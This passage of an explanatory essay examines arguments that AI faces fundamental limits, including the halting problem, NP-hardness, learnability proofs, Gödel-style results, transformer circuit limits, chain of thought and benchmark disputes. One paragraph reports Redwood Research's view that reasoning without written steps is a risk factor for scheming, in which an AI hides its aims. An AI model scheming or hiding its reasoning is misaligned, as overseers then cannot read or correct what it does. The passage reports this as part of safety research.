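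According to Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of its Grace Blackwell chips. Fu had said that a cluster of this kind was still missing from the record. Huang sells the chips, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of Astra's improvement came from the larger cluster and how much from better training methods. Dettmers expected gains from scaling to fade within two years, by December 2027, so the 400,000 GPUs that Huang says are coming online next will test that forecast better than Astra did.

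## Computational hardness and proofs that human-level AI is impossible

Dettmers's forecast concerns the cost of a given amount of arithmetic. Other claimed ceilings concern how much arithmetic a task requires, and some tasks can't be completed with any amount. Such limits would hold on every chip, so they are good candidates for fundamental limits. Several researchers have used results of this kind to argue that AI cannot match human intelligence, or cannot do so in any realistic time.

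### What is proven and what is conjectured

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable takes only a few lines. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program eventually stops. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will loop forever. H is wrong about D in both cases, so no such H can exist.

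A program could still say correctly whether most programs stop and answer "don't know" about the rest. People do no better. For example, a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on until it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that since 1742.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies the halting result to definitions of AGI. If AGI means a system that can solve any problem, it would have to solve the halting problem, so no AGI can exist. If the definition covers only some class of problems, whether AGI is possible depends on the class. Majumdar points out that people wouldn't meet a formal standard of generality either, because they are good at tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and bad at others, such as large-scale arithmetic. He also argues that no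 program can reliably certify whether a system is an AGI. That would make an AGI harder to recognise, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from building one.

The conjecture P ≠ NP concerns problems that a computer could solve given enough time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. The satisfiability problem (SAT) asks for values of yes/no variables that meet every condition in a list. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but 100 variables have 2^100 possible combinations, and a machine that tried 10^18 per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. SAT is NP-hard, which means that if it were tractable, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would be tractable too. If P ≠ NP, SAT is not tractable.

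### Hard problems that machines solve anyway

A proof of worst-case hardness shows that no efficient method handles every input. It does not show how hard typical inputs are, or how well an imperfect machine can do.

Chess illustrates both gaps. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that working out who wins from a given position in generalised chess, played on an n × n board without a fifty-move rule, takes time that grows exponentially with n. Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and current programs are far stronger than any person. Real chess has a single board size, so the theorem's exponential growth doesn't apply to it. The theorem also concerns perfect play, and a program can beat Kasparov without playing perfectly.

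The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, and the number of possible routes through 85,900 points has more than 386,000 digits. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Instead of listing the routes, their program calculated a lower limit on the length of any route, raised it step by step, and stopped when it equalled the length of the best route found. The calculation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Finding an approximate solution takes much less computation. A method from 1976 quickly finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that going directly between two points is never longer than going through a third.

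The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or humans can do, because its results mainly describe exact, fully general methods as problems grow. This is fair for chess and the travelling salesman problem, but it is too strong as a general rule, because cryptographers deliberately look for problems whose typical instances are hard. Factoring a 250-digit product of two primes took researchers about 2,700 years of processor time in 2020, and common encryption keys have 617 digits. A very capable AI would need just as much computation unless it found a better method. Nobody has proved that no better method exists, and a large quantum computer could use the fast method that Peter Shor published in 1994.

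Shor's method raises the possibility that new physics could get around the hardness of NP-hard problems, as fluorophores got around the resolution limit of microscopes. "NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality" (2005), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reviews proposals for doing this and considers success unlikely. Soap films stretched between pegs tend towards short networks, but when Aaronson tried it, the film sometimes settled on a network that wasn't the shortest. A quantum computer can search N possibilities in about √N steps, which reduces 2^100 steps to 2^50, but it can't do better if it treats the problem as a black box. A traveller who left a computer running on Earth and flew near the speed of light could come back to a finished calculation, but the energy needed for the trip would also grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Aaronson suggested treating the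 hardness of these problems as a physical principle, like the second law of thermodynamics. This principle has less support than the second law because it also depends on P ≠ NP, which is unproven.

These hardness results limit AI only if human-level thinking requires solving hard problems exactly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that it requires solving the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out what an event changes and what it leaves unchanged. The general version of this problem is intractable. But Guerzhoy (2026) observes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Fodor doesn't claim people always solve it exactly, so a machine that matched people wouldn't have to either.

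### The Ingenia theorem

Guerzhoy translates a range of sceptical arguments about language models into the terms of computer science and finds that surprisingly many are claims about learning. On this view, a computer with the right program could behave like a person, but no realistic amount of data would lead a learning method to that program. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt to prove this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that a human-like program exists, but argue that finding it by machine learning is intractable.

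They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer. A situation is a string of n bits, a behaviour is another string of bits, and for each situation some behaviours count as human-like. Dr. Ingenia can draw error-free pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, and can use any learning method, present or future. The task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits such that

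Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ (share of behaviours that are human-like) + ε(n)

where s is a random situation and ε(n) may be as small as 1/n or 1/n². If 1% of possible behaviours are human-like and ε is 1/n, then for n = 100 a program that behaves like a human 2% of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program reliably. A small chance of finding one will do.

The proof uses a more artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here every string of n bits comes with a label, 0 or 1, and someone guarantees that one of two cases holds. Either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue:

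1. Suppose a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, set K = k, and run M on it.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. With n = 100 and ε = 1/n, it should score at least 51%, which 40,000 samples can reliably distinguish from 50%.
4. Repeat this several times and keep the best program. If it beats guessing by a clear margin, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, none does.
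5. All these steps are fast, so M would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem. If there are no such methods, M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, that existing systems are "decoys" which are wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They extend the result to separate capacities such as language, perception and reasoning. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and combine the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole.

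Their argument depends on premises of very different quality:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Human thinking is a form of computation | Granted for the sake of argument |
| NP-hard problems have no fast methods, even ones that use randomness | Widely believed conjecture |
| A method that learns human behaviour would also learn any distribution a fast program can generate | Not argued for |
| Real situations are complex enough for the exponential growth to matter | Asserted |

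### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) disputes the third premise in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. In the informal argument, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 of the proof, M has to work on whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, which has nothing to do with humans. Van Rooij and colleagues' appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof is valid, but it shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

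Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as an example. The proof uses only one fact about human behaviour, that a fast program could generate it, so replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" would lead to the conclusion that learning to label the photographs is intractable. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that chose the right label out of 1,000 more than half the time. A similar substitution would rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

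A defender could reply that the theorem is about how difficulty grows with input size, so success on ImageNet, where pictures have a fixed size, doesn't contradict it. But human situations are also limited in size, so the theorem would then imply nothing about them. Hardness results for generalised chess, which allows boards of any size, likewise imply nothing about chess on a standard board.

The paper's defence rests on restricting D to distributions that a fast program can generate. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and van Rooij in a post on X suggest that this restriction is significant, presumably because human brains are themselves efficient. He replies that the restriction excludes far too little. Someone with a secret key can quickly generate coded messages that look random to any learner without the key. The distribution of these messages meets the restriction, and there is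 no evidence that ordinary human behaviour resembles it.

Some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can encrypt messages by hand, and a model that never sees the key can't learn to predict the result. Guerzhoy doesn't consider this a natural or interesting problem, because the key is left out of the training data, and anyone who selects data to defeat a learner can make learning impossible. A repaired proof would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning. It would also have to define "human-like" mathematically and deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some solutions over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a structure suited to pictures.

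Guerzhoy's rebuttal removes the proof but leaves the question open, and he does not claim to have shown the opposite. He states that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he says engineers may never find the right inductive biases. The rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper.

### Children and evolution

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem covers any efficient process, artificial or not, that goes from examples of human behaviour to a program that produces more of it. A child learning to talk from the speech of a few adults is such a process. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would therefore also rule out children learning to talk this way.

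The theorem has no exception for learners that start with the right biases, so it applies to children even though evolution gave them brains that suit the task. Adding an exception would turn the claim about AI into a claim that engineers can't find or build such biases, and there is no proof of that.

In the later paper, Guerzhoy applies the same test to evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, perhaps on one planet among a vast number, where the survivors can now ask how it happened. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable than believing in such an accident. Neither conclusion is necessary, though, because intractability is a property of an infinite family of ever larger problems, and evolution had to produce only one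 species, at one size. Evolution could have done so quickly even if P ≠ NP, and so could engineers.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Another group of arguments builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later Roger Penrose, argued that people can see that these statements are true, so human minds can do something that no machine can. The usual objection is that the unprovable statement Gödel's proof gives for a system is true only if the system is consistent, and people can't be certain that their own reasoning is consistent. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence," which everyone except Lucas can see is true.

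*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) uses incompleteness to derive limits for language models, including those paired with a separate program that checks their answers. It concedes that human reasoning has the same limits if modeled as a finite formal system, and does not claim that language models are more limited than people.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, avoid Lucas's claim about minds in general. They prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties at once:

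- Accuracy: the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- Trust: some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- Human-level reasoning: whenever a human can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The proof is the halting argument with an option to abstain. In the simplest case the system, A, always gives some reply.

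1. Write a program G that asks A whether G stops. If A answers "yes", G loops forever. If A gives any other reply, G stops.
2. If A answers "yes", it is wrong. If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because G then stops. An accurate A has to answer "don't know".
3. G therefore stops.
4. People who trust A can follow steps 1 to 3, so they have a proof that G stops. A can't give that answer, so A isn't a human-level reasoner.

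The full proof also covers systems that use randomness and systems that may never reply. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to planning and to checking whether a program ever does something on a list of harmful actions. In another version, the system must decide whether a program stops within T steps. An accurate system must either run for almost T steps or abstain, while a person can settle the question with a proof of a few lines. At a billion steps a second and T = 10^18, running for almost T steps would take about 30 years.

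A new system, A′, could be trained to answer correctly about G, but someone could then write a new program, G′, that queries A′ about G′. Relaxing the accuracy requirement doesn't help much either, since Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems whose probabilities need only be right to within 0.25.

The argument works because the person and the system are in different positions. G is built to contradict A, and nothing in it responds to the person. We can test whether this difference depends on A being a machine by putting a mathematician called Alice in its place. The program now displays the question "Will this program stop?" on her screen. It loops forever if she types "yes" and otherwise stops. If Alice never makes mistakes, she has to type "don't know". Her colleague Bob, who trusts her, can see that the program will stop. By the definition above, Alice isn't a human-level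 reasoner, because another human can solve a problem that she can't.

So the limit applies to people too and doesn't separate them from machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior, and that a system could fail on these programs and still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Failing a question that was rigged against her doesn't make Alice less than human. People also lack the first property, because they make mistakes, and the theorem doesn't rule out an AI that matches them and makes mistakes too.

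The part of the result that remains matters for safety. An AI that checks other programs and is never wrong will sometimes abstain on a program that a person could approve. This limitation seems minor as long as the affected programs are ones that call the checker on themselves, though Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such calls may become plausible as systems become more general.

### Complex systems

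Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible for a reason unrelated to self-reference. They made the case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate it and answer critics. Their argument runs like this:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Without an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing will reproduce its behaviour.
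2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. Such systems evolve, depend on context, exchange energy with their environment and have no fixed set of possible states.
3. The behaviour of complex systems is non-ergodic, which means that averages over one long history need not match averages over many possible histories.
4. Machine learning can promise good results only if the data a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. In a non-ergodic world they don't.
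5. So no one can ever obtain the model that AGI would need.

They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble. A coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average over all players grows 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses about 5% per round, because each pair of heads and tails multiplies their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average holding is about 130 times the original stake because a few players have won enormous amounts, while a typical player has about half a cent left of each dollar.

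The fourth step is correct in that good test results don't guarantee good results after the distribution changes. But the fifth step needs a proof of failure, and the absence of a guarantee isn't one. In the gamble, a player's wealth is non-ergodic, yet anyone who watches a few hundred tosses can work out the two multipliers and the odds, and predict both the average and the typical outcome. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is regular and reply that real complex systems are not. Their argument then depends less on non-ergodicity, which has a mathematical definition, than on the claim that human behaviour has too few recurrent patterns to learn from. They don't derive that claim, and they accept that language models have learned to produce mostly correct syntax.

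The first step also has a gap, because a system can perform a task without modelling whoever else performs it, as chess programs do. Landgrebe and Smith could correctly answer that chess is closed and life is open-ended. But then the difficulty is coping with an open environment, which people also have to do using only past experience, and no theorem guarantees that their habits will suit tomorrow's circumstances. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can nevertheless respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. They are strict materialists, so on their own view some physical systems can do this. They would need to show which property of brains makes it possible and why no machine could have that property.

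One possible answer is that a computer could at least simulate a brain, since physics appears to be computable. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the computability of all physics is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10^26 particles in a brain. They also argue that an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it still could not forecast an open environment.

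The reply about measurement is convincing against copying a particular brain particle by particle, but few AI engineers are trying to do that. The reply about a single history is compatible with human-level AI. Each person is also a single history and can't forecast an open environment, so a machine that simulated only one such history would be as intelligent as the person it simulated.

Landgrebe and Smith are more careful when they discuss benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that such audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but do not show that it is impossible, and they note that models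 continue to make smaller gains on tests that resist contamination.

They make a testable prediction that machines will fail tests whose material is constantly renewed so that developers can't train on it. They think machines cannot cope with token sequences that are missing from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens, so most paragraphs that people type into a language model contain sequences it has never seen, and it usually handles them. The prediction is more reasonable if it is about new kinds of situations, but then someone has to specify before the test what counts as new.

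## What one pass through a transformer cannot compute

Landgrebe and Smith ask what a machine can learn, while some theorems address what a machine could compute even if training had gone perfectly. The best developed of these theorems are about transformers. They are correct, but they apply to a transformer that answers without first generating any intermediate text.

To choose its next token, a transformer passes the numbers representing each token through a fixed stack of layers, usually a few dozen to about a hundred. Each layer applies attention, then a second component that processes each token separately. All the tokens go through a layer at the same time, so a longer text requires more arithmetic, but the number of steps that must happen one after another depends only on the number of layers.

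### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits made of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by threshold circuits whose depth is the same for every input length and whose size grows at most polynomially with that length.

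Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. They assume that the numbers inside it have a length in bits proportional to the logarithm of n, the number of tokens. For a million tokens the logarithm is about 20. In outline, and leaving out the harder parts of the proof:

1. The second component turns a few of these numbers into a few others. With so few bits, the number of possible inputs grows only as a power of n, so a circuit of fixed depth can hold all the answers in a lookup table.
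2. Attention adds up to n weighted numbers for each token. Threshold gates can add n numbers in a fixed depth.
3. Each layer therefore needs only a fixed depth, and so does a fixed stack of layers.

Changing the assumed precision does little to loosen this limit. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than is practical. Real chips have less, because they round to a fixed number of bits after every addition. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this rounding puts a single pass in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no threshold gates and can't compute whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. For example, a running total in standard 16-bit floating point stops growing at 2,048 if each step adds 1, because the next number the format can store is 2,050.

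Merrill and Sabharwal attach two caveats. The limits apply only to inputs that are long enough, and they concern exact answers.

### Shuffling five cups

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and a long list of instructions rearranges them. One instruction swaps the first two cups. Another moves every cup one place to the right and puts the last one at the front. Swapping and then moving gives EBACD, while moving and then swapping gives AEBCD. Because the order matters, counting how often each instruction occurs, which threshold gates do well, isn't enough to work out the final arrangement.

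In 1986 David Barrington proved that deciding whether such a list returns every cup to its starting place is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. With four cups the order still matters, but a threshold circuit of fixed depth can solve the problem. If a transformer of fixed depth could track five cups through lists of every length in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Nobody has proved that they differ, so this limit depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1, much as the hardness of satisfiability depends on P ≠ NP. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers widely regard equality as impossible.

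The theorem implies that a transformer of any given depth will fail at some input length, but for the cups that length could be enormous. Combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes 10 rounds for a list of 1,000 and 20 for a list of a million. A model that did one round per layer could therefore handle the longer list with 20 layers. Other tasks, such as working out the output of a large logic circuit, seem to have no such shortcut, because each gate depends on the outputs of earlier gates.

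Trained models do much worse than the theory allows. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to give the result of a series of rearrangements of five objects without writing out intermediate steps. Accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5.

### Writing the steps down

Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that a model which reads its own earlier output would "violate our formal setup". Every chatbot reads its earlier output as it generates each new token. Merrill and Sabharwal thus named the premise that chatbots break, whereas Abbe had no reason to list the premises that later microscopes dropped.

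A model that can write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, can track the cups by writing down their order after each instruction. Each new line depends only on the line before it and the next instruction, so a shallow transformer can produce it with a single lookup. Feng and colleagues describe this as increasing the effective depth from the number of layers to something proportional to the number of steps.

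"Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought" (Feng et al., 2023) proves limits on two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer of fixed depth can't answer either task directly at every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length. But a five-layer transformer can solve the expressions step by step, and a four-layer one can do the same for the equations, without getting wider as the problems get longer. In the paper's experiments, models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and also solved longer problems than they had seen in training.

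The number of steps matters. The table combines results from Li and colleagues with those from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

| Written steps for an input of length n | Steps if n = 1,000 | What a transformer of fixed depth can then compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Problems in TC0 at most |
| About log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
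| About n | 1,000 | Anything that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Ten steps add so little because ten yes-or-no tokens have only 1,024 possible combinations. A circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one. For longer chains, Li and colleagues showed that T steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates, because the model can write the output of one gate at each step. In an earlier experiment, models that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered directly, because the dots gave them more passes but carried no intermediate results.

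These proofs construct parameters by hand and don't show that training would find them. Li and colleagues' construction stores the circuit in the numbers that mark each token's position, so it needs a different model for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction changes some details of the standard architecture. They also think running a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

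In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI safety group Redwood Research measured the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete with 50% success without writing out any reasoning. That length has doubled about once a year, compared with every 182 days in an earlier study of software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. Redwood concludes that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

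The limit on a single pass may also help people oversee AI systems, because they can read the reasoning that a model has to write down. Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* treats the ability to reason without writing as a key risk factor for scheming, in which an AI hides its aims.

### The argument in *Hallucination Stations*

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, use the cost of a single pass to argue that language models can't reliably do or check complex work. Their argument has four steps:

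1. One pass over N tokens takes about N² × d operations, where d is how many numbers represent each token.
2. Many tasks take more operations than that.
3. A task that needs a certain number of steps can't be completed in fewer.
4. So a model given such a task "will unavoidably hallucinate", and no model can reliably check another's answer to it.

The third step is true, but the conclusion compares the whole task with one pass, even though a response of T tokens takes T passes. In the paper's first example, the model has to list every string of k tokens from a given set. With a set of two tokens and k = 10, there are 1,024 strings, so writing the list takes thousands of passes.

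The formula in the first step describes how computation grows for very long texts, and it is unreliable as a threshold. Sikka and Sikka report that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, always uses about 109 billion FLOP on 17 tokens. Its d is 3,072, so N² × d gives about 0.9 million, too low by a factor of more than 100,000.

The examples behind the second step have problems too. One example is matrix multiplication, which takes about n³ operations by the ordinary method. But the prompt has to contain the matrices. Two 100 × 100 matrices have 20,000 entries, so the paper's own formula, N² × d, gives a single pass of this Llama at least 1.2 × 10^12 operations, far more than the roughly 2 × 10^6 that the multiplication takes.

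Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka count about 10^17 routes to compare, assuming the checker uses no shortcuts. A method published in 1962 finds the shortest route in about n² × 2^n steps, or 4 × 10^8 for 20 cities. Sikka and Sikka support their theorem with a proven result that some problems need more time than others, but that result doesn't show that any of their examples is one of the problems that need more time.

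Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, escape the limit. Their first reason is that each pass does the same amount of computation as before, and a single step of the task may need more than that. This can happen, but the chain-of-thought proofs show that a step can be as small as one gate. Their second reason is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is correct for tasks that need exponentially many steps, though it limits the length of the chain, not what a pass can do. They also accept that several models working together can do more than one model.

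A model that can run code needs far fewer tokens, because it can write a short program and have an ordinary processor carry out the steps. The program is about the same length for a small problem as for a large one, and the processor uses much less computation per step. By Sikka and Sikka's figures, even the small Llama uses about 6 billion FLOP per token, while a processor needs a handful of operations to rearrange five cups.

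The claim about checking is even weaker if the checker doesn't have to be a language model. Proof checkers such as Lean are ordinary programs that test every line of a formal proof against fixed rules, and the time they need depends on the proof, not on how long it took to find. Someone still has to translate the original question correctly into the checker's language, and some true statements may have no proof short enough to use. To show that a route is the shortest, the solver has to supply a proof that no shorter one exists. The program that solved the 85,900-point problem supplied such a proof. Without one, Sikka and Sikka would be right that checking is hard.

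### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment by Apple researchers as evidence about reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could vary, taking 25 samples for each model and size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and none of the models could use tools.

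The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models' accuracy fell towards zero from seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves. Giving the models the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Most models failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

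Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, raised three objections:

- At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens have room for only 12 or 13 disks, and some models stated that they were cutting their answers short.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models as failing those cases.
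- When Lawsen asked for a program that solves 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, the models he tested were very accurate and used under 5,000 tokens. He notes that he ran too few trials for a firm result.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion because the failures began well within the token limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which looks more like losing track of the puzzle than running out of tokens. They had excluded tools because they wanted to measure reasoning, and well-known programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data.

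Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 trials for each setting. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few moves are legal.

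Lawsen was right about the unsolvable puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues were right that the token limit doesn't explain the Hanoi failures. The experiment tested early-2025 models without tools, so it shows how reliably they kept track of a long procedure but is little evidence of what an AI system with a code interpreter could do.

### Errors over many steps

A model that has learned the procedure can still fail if it makes occasional mistakes. If each move is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of 255 correct moves in a row is 0.99^255, or about 8%. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance is about 77%.

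One remedy is to check each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to a separate agent and chose the answer by a vote among repeated model calls. If each call independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three of five calls are wrong is about 10^-8, and the chance of this happening at least once in a million moves is about 1%. In practice, errors weren't fully independent, and a few moves needed many more votes than the rest.

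Multiplying success rates can also make long tasks look harder than they are. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on chains of 20 dependent tasks that involve calls to other software. The model passed the separate tasks 94.9% of the time on average, which predicts a pass rate of 0.949^20, or about 35%, for whole chains. It passed 72.7% of them. Part of the gap arises because the grading checks only the final task and the earlier results it depends on.

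Some designs still struggle to track a changing state. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that weaker systems lost track after instructions that swap items, but followed changes to a number more logically. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues wrote lists of rearrangements as computer code that prints some intermediate results. Transformers failed to learn the task. Certain linear recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one token to the next, succeeded, but they could do worse than non-linear ones when parts of the code were hidden.

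*LatLM* (2026) tested methods that write several lines of working at once to save time, on the task of following a state through a sequence of rearrangements of eight items. Every model was correct up to 24 steps, and one parallel method, LCLM, needed only a fifth as many rounds as writing one line at a time. At 32 steps LCLM failed almost every time, although it completed all the lines when the prompt supplied the correct inputs. The method that remained correct saved no rounds. The length at which LCLM failed changed with the amount of training, so the 32-step limit comes from the training rather than the design.

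### Total computation

A system that writes out its steps and runs programs can still solve only problems that fit within its total computation, which is the number of tokens it writes times the computation per token, plus the computation its tools do. This limit is fundamental because no design can finish a task in fewer operations than the task requires. If each step depends on the one before, adding chips doesn't make the chain finish sooner. At 100 tokens per second, a million one-token steps take almost three hours.

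Showing that this limit puts a ceiling on a particular capability requires proving how many operations the task needs, and nobody has done that for most tasks people care about. In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves is known. Listing every move for 64 disks requires 1.8 × 10^19 lines, which would take a machine writing a billion lines per second about 585 years. But a short calculation gives any single move from its position in the list, without working through the earlier ones.

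## Learning-theory bounds and scaling laws

A system can have enough computation for a task but not enough information. Learning theory studies what a learner can infer from a given set of examples, and people have interpreted several of its results as ceilings on AI capability.

### No free lunch

Suppose an input is a string of ten yes/no values, so there are 1,024 possible inputs, and each has a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of 1,000 inputs and has to guess the other 24. There are 2^24 (about 17 million) ways to label those 24, all consistent with what the learner has seen. If all of these labelings are equally likely, the learner can infer nothing about the unknown labels from the known ones, and any method gets half of the 24 wrong on average.

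David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem in the 1990s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a simple version. If there are k possible labels and all target functions are equally likely, the expected error on unseen inputs is (k − 1)/k, for any algorithm and any set of training data. For an algorithm that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, that would be 99.9%.

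The theorem averages over all possible target functions, and almost all of them are noise, so it does not show that no general learner can exist, though it is sometimes read that way. A function's 1,024 labels can be written as a string of bits, and the string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Because there are far fewer short programs than strings, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. The average therefore consists almost entirely of functions with no pattern that any learner, human or machine, could learn.

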